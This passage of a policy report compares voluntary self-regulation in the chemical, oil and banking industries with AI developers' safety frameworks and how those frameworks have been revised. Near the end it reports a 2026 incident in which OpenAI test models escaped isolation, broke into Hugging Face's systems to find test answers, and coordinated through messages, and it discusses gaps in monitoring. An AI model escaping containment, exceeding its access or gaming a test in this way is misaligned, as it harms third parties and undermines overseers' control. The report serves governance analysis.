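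The auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants to check that it has a working system for setting goals, measuring progress and correcting problems, but they don't set a limit on its emissions. The company must renew its certificate every three years.

This change was informative because it applied to all members, not just the careful ones that might have volunteered for an audit. The published version of *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared how emissions changed after 2005 at members' plants and at other chemical plants, using instrumental variables to correct for companies choosing whether to join the programme. Certification had no discernible effect on emissions.

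Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used the same approach to study accidents at 1,136 plants and also found that certification had no significant effect on their frequency or severity. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. But if the lack of outside auditors were the only reason for Responsible Care's poor results, we would expect a clearer improvement.

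### Why did ISO 14001 do better?

Factories certified to ISO 14001 undergo outside audits. Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification prevented about 25 days of air pollution law violations a year. They measured whether factories obeyed the law, not how much the factories emitted.

Because factories chose whether to join, Potoski and Prakash used each factory's past violations, government inspections, size and surroundings to predict whether it would do so. They then used these predictions to adjust their comparison of certified and uncertified factories. Factories that had been in violation about half the time were the most likely to join, while those with perfect or terrible records were the least likely.

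The adjustment assumed that a factory's emissions influenced whether it joined but didn't otherwise affect whether it obeyed the law. This is doubtful, since a factory with more emissions may have more rules to break, but the results did not depend on this assumption. The estimated benefit was smaller among factories with perfect records, which makes sense because they had less to improve.

Certification could help a factory obey the law even if its managers cared little about the environment. Setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per factory. The system gave the factory an orderly way to find out which rules applied to it and where it was breaking them. Some violations result from ignorance, and a manager who discovers one can fix it before an inspector arrives.

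Research on whether ISO 14001 reduces pollution has produced mixed results. Vidovic and colleagues describe one study that found no link between certification and lower emissions, and others that found certified factories cut their pollution more than uncertified ones. There is therefore stronger evidence that the standard improves legal compliance than that it reduces pollution.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) asked when companies keep a promise to police themselves. They studied American factories subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had joined a federal scheme that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. To limit selection effects, Short and Toffel compared these factories with similar ones that had not joined.

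Factories were more likely to keep their promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. A company that signs up to escape a particular threat may lose interest once the threat has passed, whereas regular inspections continue. Scrutiny of competitors probably helps because a company that spends money on compliance is then less likely to lose business to one that doesn't.

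Factories with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through, which suggests that self-regulation may not reform the worst companies. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

### Offshore oil before and after Deepwater Horizon

In the early 1990s, the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling considered requiring oil companies to have a formal system for managing safety. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, published a voluntary standard for such systems in 1993. It recommended that companies analyse hazards, write down safe procedures, train their workers and investigate accidents. The agency held off on a requirement to see whether companies would adopt the standard.

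The agency was still relying on voluntary adoption in 2009, when it proposed to make parts of the recommended practice compulsory. BP opposed the proposal in September, writing that the industry's voluntary programmes had been very successful. On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

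Shortly before the blowout, the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was keeping oil and gas out. They reduced the pressure inside the well and watched whether it rose again, which would mean that something was leaking in. It rose repeatedly, but they persuaded themselves that the explanation was harmless. According to the National Commission, the presidential inquiry into the disaster, neither federal regulations nor written industry standards required this test or explained how to carry it out or interpret it.

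The Commission, which reported in January 2011, thought that API could not reliably write safety standards because it was also the industry's main lobbyist. A strict standard would raise its members' costs and might encourage the government to write an equally strict law. An industry representative told the Commission that API's standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", meaning a level that almost every company could already meet. Federal regulators had copied many of API's standards into their own rules, so any weaknesses in them became part of the law.

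API had a reasonable case for writing standards. Its members understood deepwater drilling far better than the government did, and the agency had too few engineers to write every rule itself. A similar shortage had led the FAA to rely on Boeing's employees. But regulators who depend on an industry's knowledge need a way to judge its advice.

The Commission proposed a safety institute modeled on INPO, separate from API, to supplement stronger government regulation. It recognised that INPO would be hard to copy. Oil companies bid against each other for drilling rights and guard their technology, so they have more to keep from visiting competitors than the old nuclear utilities did. The oil industry also had no close equivalent to the utilities' mutual insurer, and BP largely insured itself.

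API responded in 2011 by creating the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation, despite the Commission's advice. The Center shares lessons from accidents and publishes combined safety figures for its members. It doesn't issue public grades that would let an insurer or a partner identify the worst company.

The government meanwhile made API's recommended practice compulsory in October 2010. It later required companies to use accredited outside auditors, and the Center accredits them. In this narrow area, the Center's work has legal force, much as INPO's does in training. Offshore drilling may well be safer as a result, but the government also introduced new equipment rules and reorganised the regulator at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the Center has contributed.

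### Banks that measured their own risk

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from major economies, has no legal power over any bank. It publishes minimum standards, and governments decide whether to make them law. Its Basel II accord of 2004 is the closest precedent for AI developers under-measuring their own risks, because it let banks estimate their own risk and based the capital they had to hold against losses on those estimates.

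A bank's capital is, roughly, the money that belongs to its shareholders. It absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Shareholders usually prefer the bank to hold less capital for each loan, since the bank can then lend more and earn more on the same investment.

Under the first Basel accord, a bank needed the same capital for a loan to almost any company, safe or risky. In an interview with IMFS, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, the economist Vikrant Vig compares this to a flat tax. It penalised banks for holding very safe loans. Basel II was supposed to correct this by linking the requirement more closely to risk. A bank could use a standardised method or, with its supervisor's approval, estimate each borrower's chance of default with its own model. The amount of capital it needed was then

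8% × risk weight × size of the loan

The Committee supplied a formula that turns the estimated chance of default into a risk weight. For a €10 million company loan with an average maturity of two and a half years, on which the bank would lose 45% in a default, the original Basel II formula gives these figures:

| Estimated chance of default within a year | Risk weight | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
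| 0.5% | 69.6% | €557,000 |
| 1.0% | 92.3% | €739,000 |
| 1.5% | 105.6% | €845,000 |

If the true chance of default is 1% and the bank's model gives 0.5%, the bank needs €182,000 less capital, a saving of about a quarter. A bank that did this with all its loans could lend a third more with the same capital. No individual loan would look suspicious, because a borrower with a 1% chance of default will probably repay.

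In 2013 the Basel Committee published a comparison of how large banks calculated their risk weights. About three-quarters of the variation between banks came from real differences in how risky their assets were. Much of the rest came from differences in how banks and their supervisors applied the rules. For the comparison, 32 banks estimated the risk of the same borrowers. Differences in these estimates could move a reported capital ratio of 10% up or down by two percentage points for the most extreme banks, though most were within one point.

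That comparison shows that banks disagreed, but not which were wrong. Many of the borrowers were governments, other banks and big companies, which default so rarely that there are few defaults to check the estimates against.

In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig used records of individual German loans to check the estimates against actual defaults. They found that the estimates banks used for regulatory purposes were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. In the example above, an error of 0.5 points reduced the capital by a quarter.

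German banks moved their loans to the new system in stages from 2007, so one bank could have some loans under its own models and others under the standardised method. This let Behn and colleagues compare loans within the same bank, which removes many of the differences between banks that chose the models and banks that didn't. Loans under the models had lower risk weights but defaulted more often.

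The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their loan officers knew the loans were riskier. That makes the models' errors harder to explain as an innocent result of using data from good years and not foreseeing the financial crisis. In the version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022, Behn and colleagues also report that banks understated risk more when they had more to gain from it. Supervisors had approved the models, but they could not easily tell whether a bank had made an honest mistake or understated risk for its own benefit.

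The large banks that adopted the models needed less capital and expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that hadn't. Under-measurement can therefore spread through competition, because a bank that reports its risks honestly has to hold more capital than its rivals and may lose customers to them.

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to limit how much banks could reduce their required capital by using their own models. Under this floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets, the figure from which its required capital is calculated, can't be less than 72.5% of what the standardised method would give. If the standardised method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €55 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. The European Union began to phase in the floor in 2025, 18 years after Germany introduced the models.

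The floor limits under-measurement but doesn't eliminate it. If all of a bank's loans are like the one in the example, and the standardised method requires €800,000 for each, the floor is €580,000 per loan. A bank that halves its estimate from 1% to 0.5% must then hold €580,000 instead of €557,000, but it still saves €159,000 per loan. The floor can also force a bank with unusually safe loans to hold more capital than it needs, which partly restores the problem that Basel II was meant to solve. Behn and colleagues nevertheless favour simpler rules, because complicated ones had made it easier for banks to understate their risks.

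AI developers have a similar reason to underestimate risk, and their estimates are harder to check. A bank can compare its estimates with the defaults on thousands of loans each year, but nobody can wait for a series of biological attacks to find out whether a developer's tests were accurate. The equivalent of the Basel floor would be a set of safeguards required for every highly capable model, regardless of its developer's test results.

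### What separated the programmes that changed conduct from those that didn't?

Outside audits can't fully explain the difference in results, because ISO 14001 and the later version of Responsible Care both had them. Responsible Care's members could choose a combined certificate that satisfied both programmes. The difference may come partly from what researchers measured. A factory can avoid a fine by fixing a violation of pollution law that an auditor finds, but cutting emissions that are already lawful costs money and brings little reward.

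Voluntary programmes seem to have worked best when companies already had something to lose from failing. Factories risked fines, and chemical companies risked explosions in their own plants. A programme could then help by showing managers what to fix and keeping their attention on it. There is much less evidence that voluntary programmes persuaded competing companies to give up a large legal profit.

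Who wrote the standard and who did the measuring also mattered. Chemical companies set their own pollution targets, API's standards had to suit the companies it lobbied for, and banks estimated the risks that determined their own costs. Governments eventually responded with binding rules in offshore oil and banking, but only after a disaster in oil and many years in banking.

King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or an independent certifier, but it is difficult for outsiders to become informed. King and Lenox needed the emissions reports that federal law required from every large plant to show that Responsible Care's members were not improving faster than other companies. They warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

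## What have AI developers promised, and who can change the promise?

In May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI signed, as did companies from China, France and the United Arab Emirates. A few had already published safety frameworks, and the others promised to do the same.

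### The Seoul commitments

Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company had to publish a framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The company would name thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It would explain how it had chosen them, monitor how close its models were to reaching them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. If no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

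That is a strong promise, but each company decides how strict it is, because the commitments don't limit how high a threshold can be. Companies should take advice on thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments, but only "as appropriate". They must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess their risks and their adherence to the framework, but no organisation is responsible for checking.

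The companies' approaches to all eight paragraphs of the commitments "may evolve in the future", as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. This includes the paragraph containing the promise not to develop or deploy a model, so a company that withdraws this promise and explains why can argue that it is still honouring what it signed at Seoul.

### Who decides under the companies' own frameworks?

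The table compares how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind address the risk of chemical and biological weapons, which all three cover. Anthropic's column describes version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December 2026. OpenAI's describes version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. Google DeepMind's describes the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, except where the column gives another date.

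| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | The model gives novices meaningful help in producing a known threat ("High") | The model helps people with low to medium resources to cause severe harm |
| Test | No fixed test; staff weigh evaluations and other evidence | Automated tests, then closer study by experts | "Early warning" tests, meant to raise an alert before a model reaches the threshold |
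| Required response | Safeguards at least as strong as the present ones, including filters and access controls | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, plus security controls | A response plan, and a safety case before general release |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from an internal committee; the board can overrule them | Internal governance bodies |
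| Who can amend the framework | The board, on a proposal from the same two people | OpenAI's leadership, by the same process | Google |
| Does the duty depend on competitors? | Promises to delay development do | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them | Google said in February 2025 that its adoption of the measures might depend on what others did |

At all three companies, insiders judge whether a model has reached the threshold and can also change the threshold. Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, but the policy doesn't give the Trust a veto over amendments.

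OpenAI can use its exception for competitors only if it publicly acknowledges that it is lowering its safeguards, judges that this doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and stays more protective than the rival. These conditions are better than none, but the last is weak if the rival is careless. If OpenAI's filters stopped 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could let its rate fall to 41% and still be more protective. The limit on how far it could go would then be the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI judges for itself.

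OpenAI is also changing its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the plan on 18 August, when a model called Astra was approaching the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

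When a company rewrites its safety rules just as a model reaches their thresholds, outsiders have good reason to compare the old and new versions, though the new rules may well be stricter. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. The company was working on a framework to put this into practice.

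Meta and xAI chose quite different kinds of threshold. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model if experts found that it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack and Meta could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" makes the threshold depend on competitors. Once a rival's model offers the same help, Meta's model no longer meets the threshold, even though it is just as dangerous.

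xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 gave a number. Before release, a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. An outsider could check that fairly easily, but it measures how often the model refuses to help and not how much it could help someone who got past the refusals. Meta and xAI both apply and revise their frameworks without needing anyone else's approval.

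### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic is the best-documented case of a developer changing its own promise, because it has published every version of its policy since 2023. It has also revised the policy unusually often, with nine versions in under three years.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher numbers for greater danger. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic also promised to define the tests for each level by the time it had developed models at the level below.

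Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but made the tests much less specific. Anthropic had previously promised to use 1% of a model's computing power to draw out its abilities, and to keep a safety margin large enough to give warning before a sixfold increase in the scale of training. It replaced both figures with general requirements because new research could make specific methods out of date and nobody could yet calculate a reliable margin.

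Anthropic also extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In its account of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that its latest round was three days late and says that the short interval led to rushed work. That is a sensible reason to change the rule, but the change also removed a deadline that the company had missed, and outsiders can easily spot a missed deadline.

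The two revisions of 2025 came shortly before the next level, ASL-3, took effect. In March, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level's tests in advance, which it now considered an unnecessary complication. On 14 May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security requirement. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people its security had to stop, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders, including employees acting on their own. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time.

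Anthropic explained that the main danger at this level came from many users getting past a model's filters, and that few employees were capable of stealing the model. That may be right. The timing resembles the earlier hypothetical of a company that amends its framework two weeks before a launch, but outsiders can't tell whether the old wording would have delayed Claude Opus 4.

### What version 3.0 changed

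Anthropic's central promise remained in place until February 2026. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

Anthropic split that promise in two in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. One part lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The other recommends what the whole industry should do to keep the risk low. In the current version (2026), the company says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

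The gap between the two parts is widest for AI that could automate AI research itself. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even a team backed by a powerful government could not steal it and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep comprehensive records of how it develops AI, test its models' behaviour and publish reports. These steps are useful, and some would be expensive, but Anthropic could take all of them and still have a model that a foreign intelligence service could steal. Anthropic admits in the policy that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

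Anthropic publishes more detailed goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls them public goals and says they are "not hard commitments". It has met some early. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months ahead of its target.

An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still delay a model that crosses the automated research threshold. There are two such cases:

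- Anthropic is clearly ahead, with no competitor about to develop a similar model. It will then delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can show that they have contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

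Suppose instead that three developers are equally advanced and one of them is careless. Neither promise would apply, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all of its competitors would be careful. Anthropic would also lose most by waiting in this situation. The policy adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances, which is much weaker than a promise to pause.

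If OpenAI and Google adopted the second promise too, each would need strong evidence about the other two before it had to delay. None of them can easily inspect a rival's safeguards. A standards body that all three trusted could provide this evidence and so activate promises that would otherwise have no effect. A single careless competitor outside the body could still release everyone else from the promise to delay.

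Anthropic did create some new checks. It must publish a risk report every three to six months. If it considers the risk from its models significant, it must say so and explain why the benefits justify the risk. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models would be just as dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

### The revisions since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Two of these revisions concerned the threshold for automated research, which a model can reach if AI doubles the pace of AI progress.

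In April, Anthropic clarified what it meant by doubling. Researchers who get twice as much done may not produce twice as much progress, because other things, such as a shortage of computing power, can hold them back. Anthropic chose progress as the measure. In its example, a developer normally uses 3 times as much computing power each year and makes its methods 3 times as efficient, which together are worth a 9-fold increase in scale. At double the pace it would fit two such years into one:

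9 × 9 = 81

In July, Anthropic ruled out another interpretation, which would measure AI's effect against the pace of progress without AI. Suppose progress used to be 9-fold a year and would now be 3-fold without AI's help, but AI brings it back to 9-fold. AI has then doubled the pace relative to 3-fold, since two years at that rate also make 9-fold, but progress is no faster than it used to be. Under the July wording, Anthropic would not have reached the threshold. Its reason is that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and here the old trend continues.

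Both decisions are defensible, and both make the threshold harder to reach than it would be under a broad reading of the February text. Anthropic nevertheless announced on 10 November that it had reached the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than on its existing models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the announcement from a filing for Anthropic's stock market listing.

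Some other changes strengthened oversight, while others weakened it. In April, the Trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic stopped promising to show the unredacted reports to all employees with regular clearance and instead promised to show them to at least 200. It cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. If fewer employees read the reports, fewer can notice a misleading omission and object.

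### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Anthropic's main defence is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. It argues in its policy that if one company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that stopped would also lose its influence over the industry and its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

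Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced version 3.0. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce clear evidence and persuade governments to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

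Governments had meanwhile moved slowly, and some of the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic also pointed out that it could have kept the old promise and defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it thought this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. Outsiders can judge an open change more easily than a quiet redefinition.

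Anthropic also says that it always meant the policy to be a "living document", and the record supports this. The first version included a commitment to update it regularly. Since October 2024, a footnote in the published policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to regulate.

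Critics reply that competition, Anthropic's reason for withdrawing its promise, was what made the promise valuable. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. A pledge to pause means little if it applies only when pausing would not put the company at a disadvantage, and people who joined, funded or praised Anthropic because of the pledge had reason to expect more. Critics also expect governments and rivals to discount similar promises from now on. If the company best known for its caution gives up a commitment before keeping it requires a sacrifice, others may assume that every developer will do the same.

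The argument about a lone pause depends on the predictions that rivals would not slow down and that Anthropic makes them more careful by staying at the front. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), defends the second prediction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says these companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

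Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this tactic but doubts the strategy. Anthropic encourages its rivals to build more powerful AI faster as well as to adopt its safety practices, which he considers "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can set a good example without being in the lead. If so, a careful company that paused and fell to second place would lose less of its influence than the argument implies.

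Anthropic has since slowed down on its own. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he presents a slower pace as necessary. The delay is evidence that a company can be more cautious than its written promises require, but it is voluntary, so Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses.

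Version 3.0 fits this report's definition of rewriting. Anthropic changed what it had to do on reaching a threshold because it expected to be unable to comply, and it said it wanted to make the change "before we reach these higher levels". The old policy allowed amendments, so replacing it was not a breach, but outsiders who had relied on the old promise still lost it. How much they lost is hard to measure because Anthropic had never fully defined the safeguards for the higher levels.

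### What a compliance check would miss

Suppose a framework requires filters that stop 99% of dangerous requests, and a company's filters stop 99.2%. Its next model is harder to control, and the filters stop only 95%. The company lowers the requirement to 90% before releasing the model. An inspector who checks each model against the framework in force at its release will find that the company complied both times, and by a wider margin the second time. Yet the second model's filters let through 5% of dangerous requests, about six times the first model's 0.8%.

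Anthropic's policy provides for a similar inspection. About once a year, the company commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". For version 3.0, a reviewer could check that the board had approved the text, that the Trust had been able to comment and that Anthropic had published it on time. These checks would not show whether the new promise was weaker than the old one. The reviewer also might not have known about the change beforehand, because Anthropic may publish an amendment on the day it takes effect.

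The outside reviews of risk reports are more thorough, since the reviewers can challenge Anthropic's reasoning and recommend further precautions. Anthropic must commission a review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and omits important information. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision.

A standards body could start with the old versions, which Anthropic keeps on its website. The company also provides copies with the changes marked for most of the small revisions, but not for version 3.0, which replaced almost the whole text. Comparing the wording would not be enough. When a company replaces a list of security controls with a duty to make "a strong argument" for safety, the new rule could be stricter or looser, depending on who judges the argument. The body would have to apply both versions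 to the same model and check whether the old version would have delayed that model.

Even then, a standards body could only report the difference unless its members had agreed to limits on amendments. They could agree, for example, that a weaker rule can't apply to a model already in training. Under that limit, Anthropic would have had to meet the older security requirement for Claude Opus 4, including protection against most insiders, or admit publicly that it had not.

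## Have AI developers kept to their own thresholds?

Developers hold most of the evidence about whether they keep to their thresholds, so researchers have mainly studied what developers disclose. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), one of the few systematic studies, scored 16 companies on eight promises. Fifteen of the companies signed the commitments in 2023, and Apple signed in 2024.

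Wang and colleagues split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. A company earned a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, at 13%.

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The average was 17%, or 8 of a possible 48 points, and 11 companies earned none. Some of those 11 may have poor security, while others may have good security that they prefer not to describe to potential thieves. A few hardly develop models at all.

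These scores measure what developers disclose, not whether they keep to their thresholds. A developer could publish detailed test results showing that its model was past a dangerous threshold, release the model anyway and still earn the points for reporting, while a careful company that disclosed nothing would earn none.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. Membership may have encouraged them to disclose more, but this could easily be a selection effect, since they are large companies with staff to write such documents and were among the first to sign. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish evidence of what they did to meet each promise and of whether they would have done it anyway.

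It is easier to check whether companies published the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul than whether they kept to the thresholds in them. The number of signatories had grown from 16 to 20 by late 2025, but only 12 had published a framework. The deadline for the original signatories had passed that February.

### Late and missing safety reports

Outsiders learn how close a model is to a threshold mainly from the safety report, or system card, that its developer publishes. In 2025 several developers released models without one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its report about three weeks later, saying the first release had been experimental. OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not a frontier model. xAI missed its own May deadline for a final safety framework and released Grok 4 in July without a report. It published both documents in August.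 An adviser to xAI said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities before releasing it.

These companies broke or stretched promises about reporting, which doesn't show that any of their models exceeded a threshold. But a late report makes a breach harder to discover in the weeks after a launch, when the developer has the most to gain from it.

### When a developer can't rule a threshold out

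Developers have sometimes been stricter than their test results required. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that it did. OpenAI began strengthening its biological safeguards that June, as its models approached the High threshold. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that by December the company was planning as though new models could pose a high risk. It was also preparing extra cybersecurity safeguards.

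This precaution addresses under-measurement well because an inconclusive test no longer counts in favour of release. However, it is a much smaller burden for a company whose safeguards are nearly ready, so these cases are only moderate evidence of restraint.

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaching its own framework by leaving out safeguards against misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. The group argued that the framework required these safeguards for any model at that level. OpenAI, which both wrote the framework and decides what it means, replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require them only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

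OpenAI had weakened some of its rules in April 2025. It had previously said that it would not release a model posing more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). The new rules allowed it to release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and added the exception for competitors. The change was smaller than it sounds, because the old framework scored the risk that remained after safeguards, whereas the new one classifies what the model can do without them. OpenAI also moved the risk of political manipulation from the framework to its terms of service, so the framework no longer sets a threshold for it. It isn't clear that any planned release depended on these changes, so they are a weaker example of a developer rewriting its rules than Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause.

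### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. Many copies of the model, working as agents, left messages for one another and shared what they had found, though a few refused to take part.

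Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm three days later. On 20 July OpenAI linked the attack to its own models, and it said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise how serious this was. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed executives, worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to go as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The Times relied on employees who were not authorised to speak and on messages it had seen.

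OpenAI accepts that the incident "should never have occurred" and that it should have responded faster to some early signals. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review that this and several other escapes were accidents involving the same few experimental models and the same flawed testing procedures, which OpenAI has since dropped. According to *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), Chen also said the company now monitors all training runs and has moved 5–10% of its computing resources from training to safety.

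OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards against severe harm during development only for models at the Critical level. OpenAI had not classed the research model involved in the accident as Critical and had no plans to deploy it, so a gap in the framework exempted the model from most requirements.

The evidence better supports the claim that OpenAI's tests underestimated its models' abilities. A model reaches the Critical cybersecurity threshold if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The agents had broken into another company without any human direction, yet OpenAI later described a different model, Astra, as the first it had designated Critical. OpenAI could reasonably reply that one break-in doesn't prove the ability to attack well-defended targets, and that the agents had used some passwords and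 keys that people had left exposed online. But OpenAI also found that the agents could do far more by pooling their work than any one of them could alone. Testing a single agent could therefore place a model below a threshold that a group of agents would exceed.

To measure a model's full capabilities, a developer has to switch off the safeguards that make it refuse, and OpenAI had done so for the tests involved in the incident. But it had also not applied its system for monitoring models' reasoning to these tests, though it could have done so without making the agents less capable. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

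### Did a threshold stop the training?

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work between July and October.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The incident and early evidence about Astra |
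| From 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | It could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | It wanted more evidence that its safeguards worked and its models were aligned |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model had escaped from an offline training environment |

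OpenAI's decision of 7 August is the clearest case of a threshold changing what the company did. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused non-compliant work on Astra and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would also slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as its framework required.

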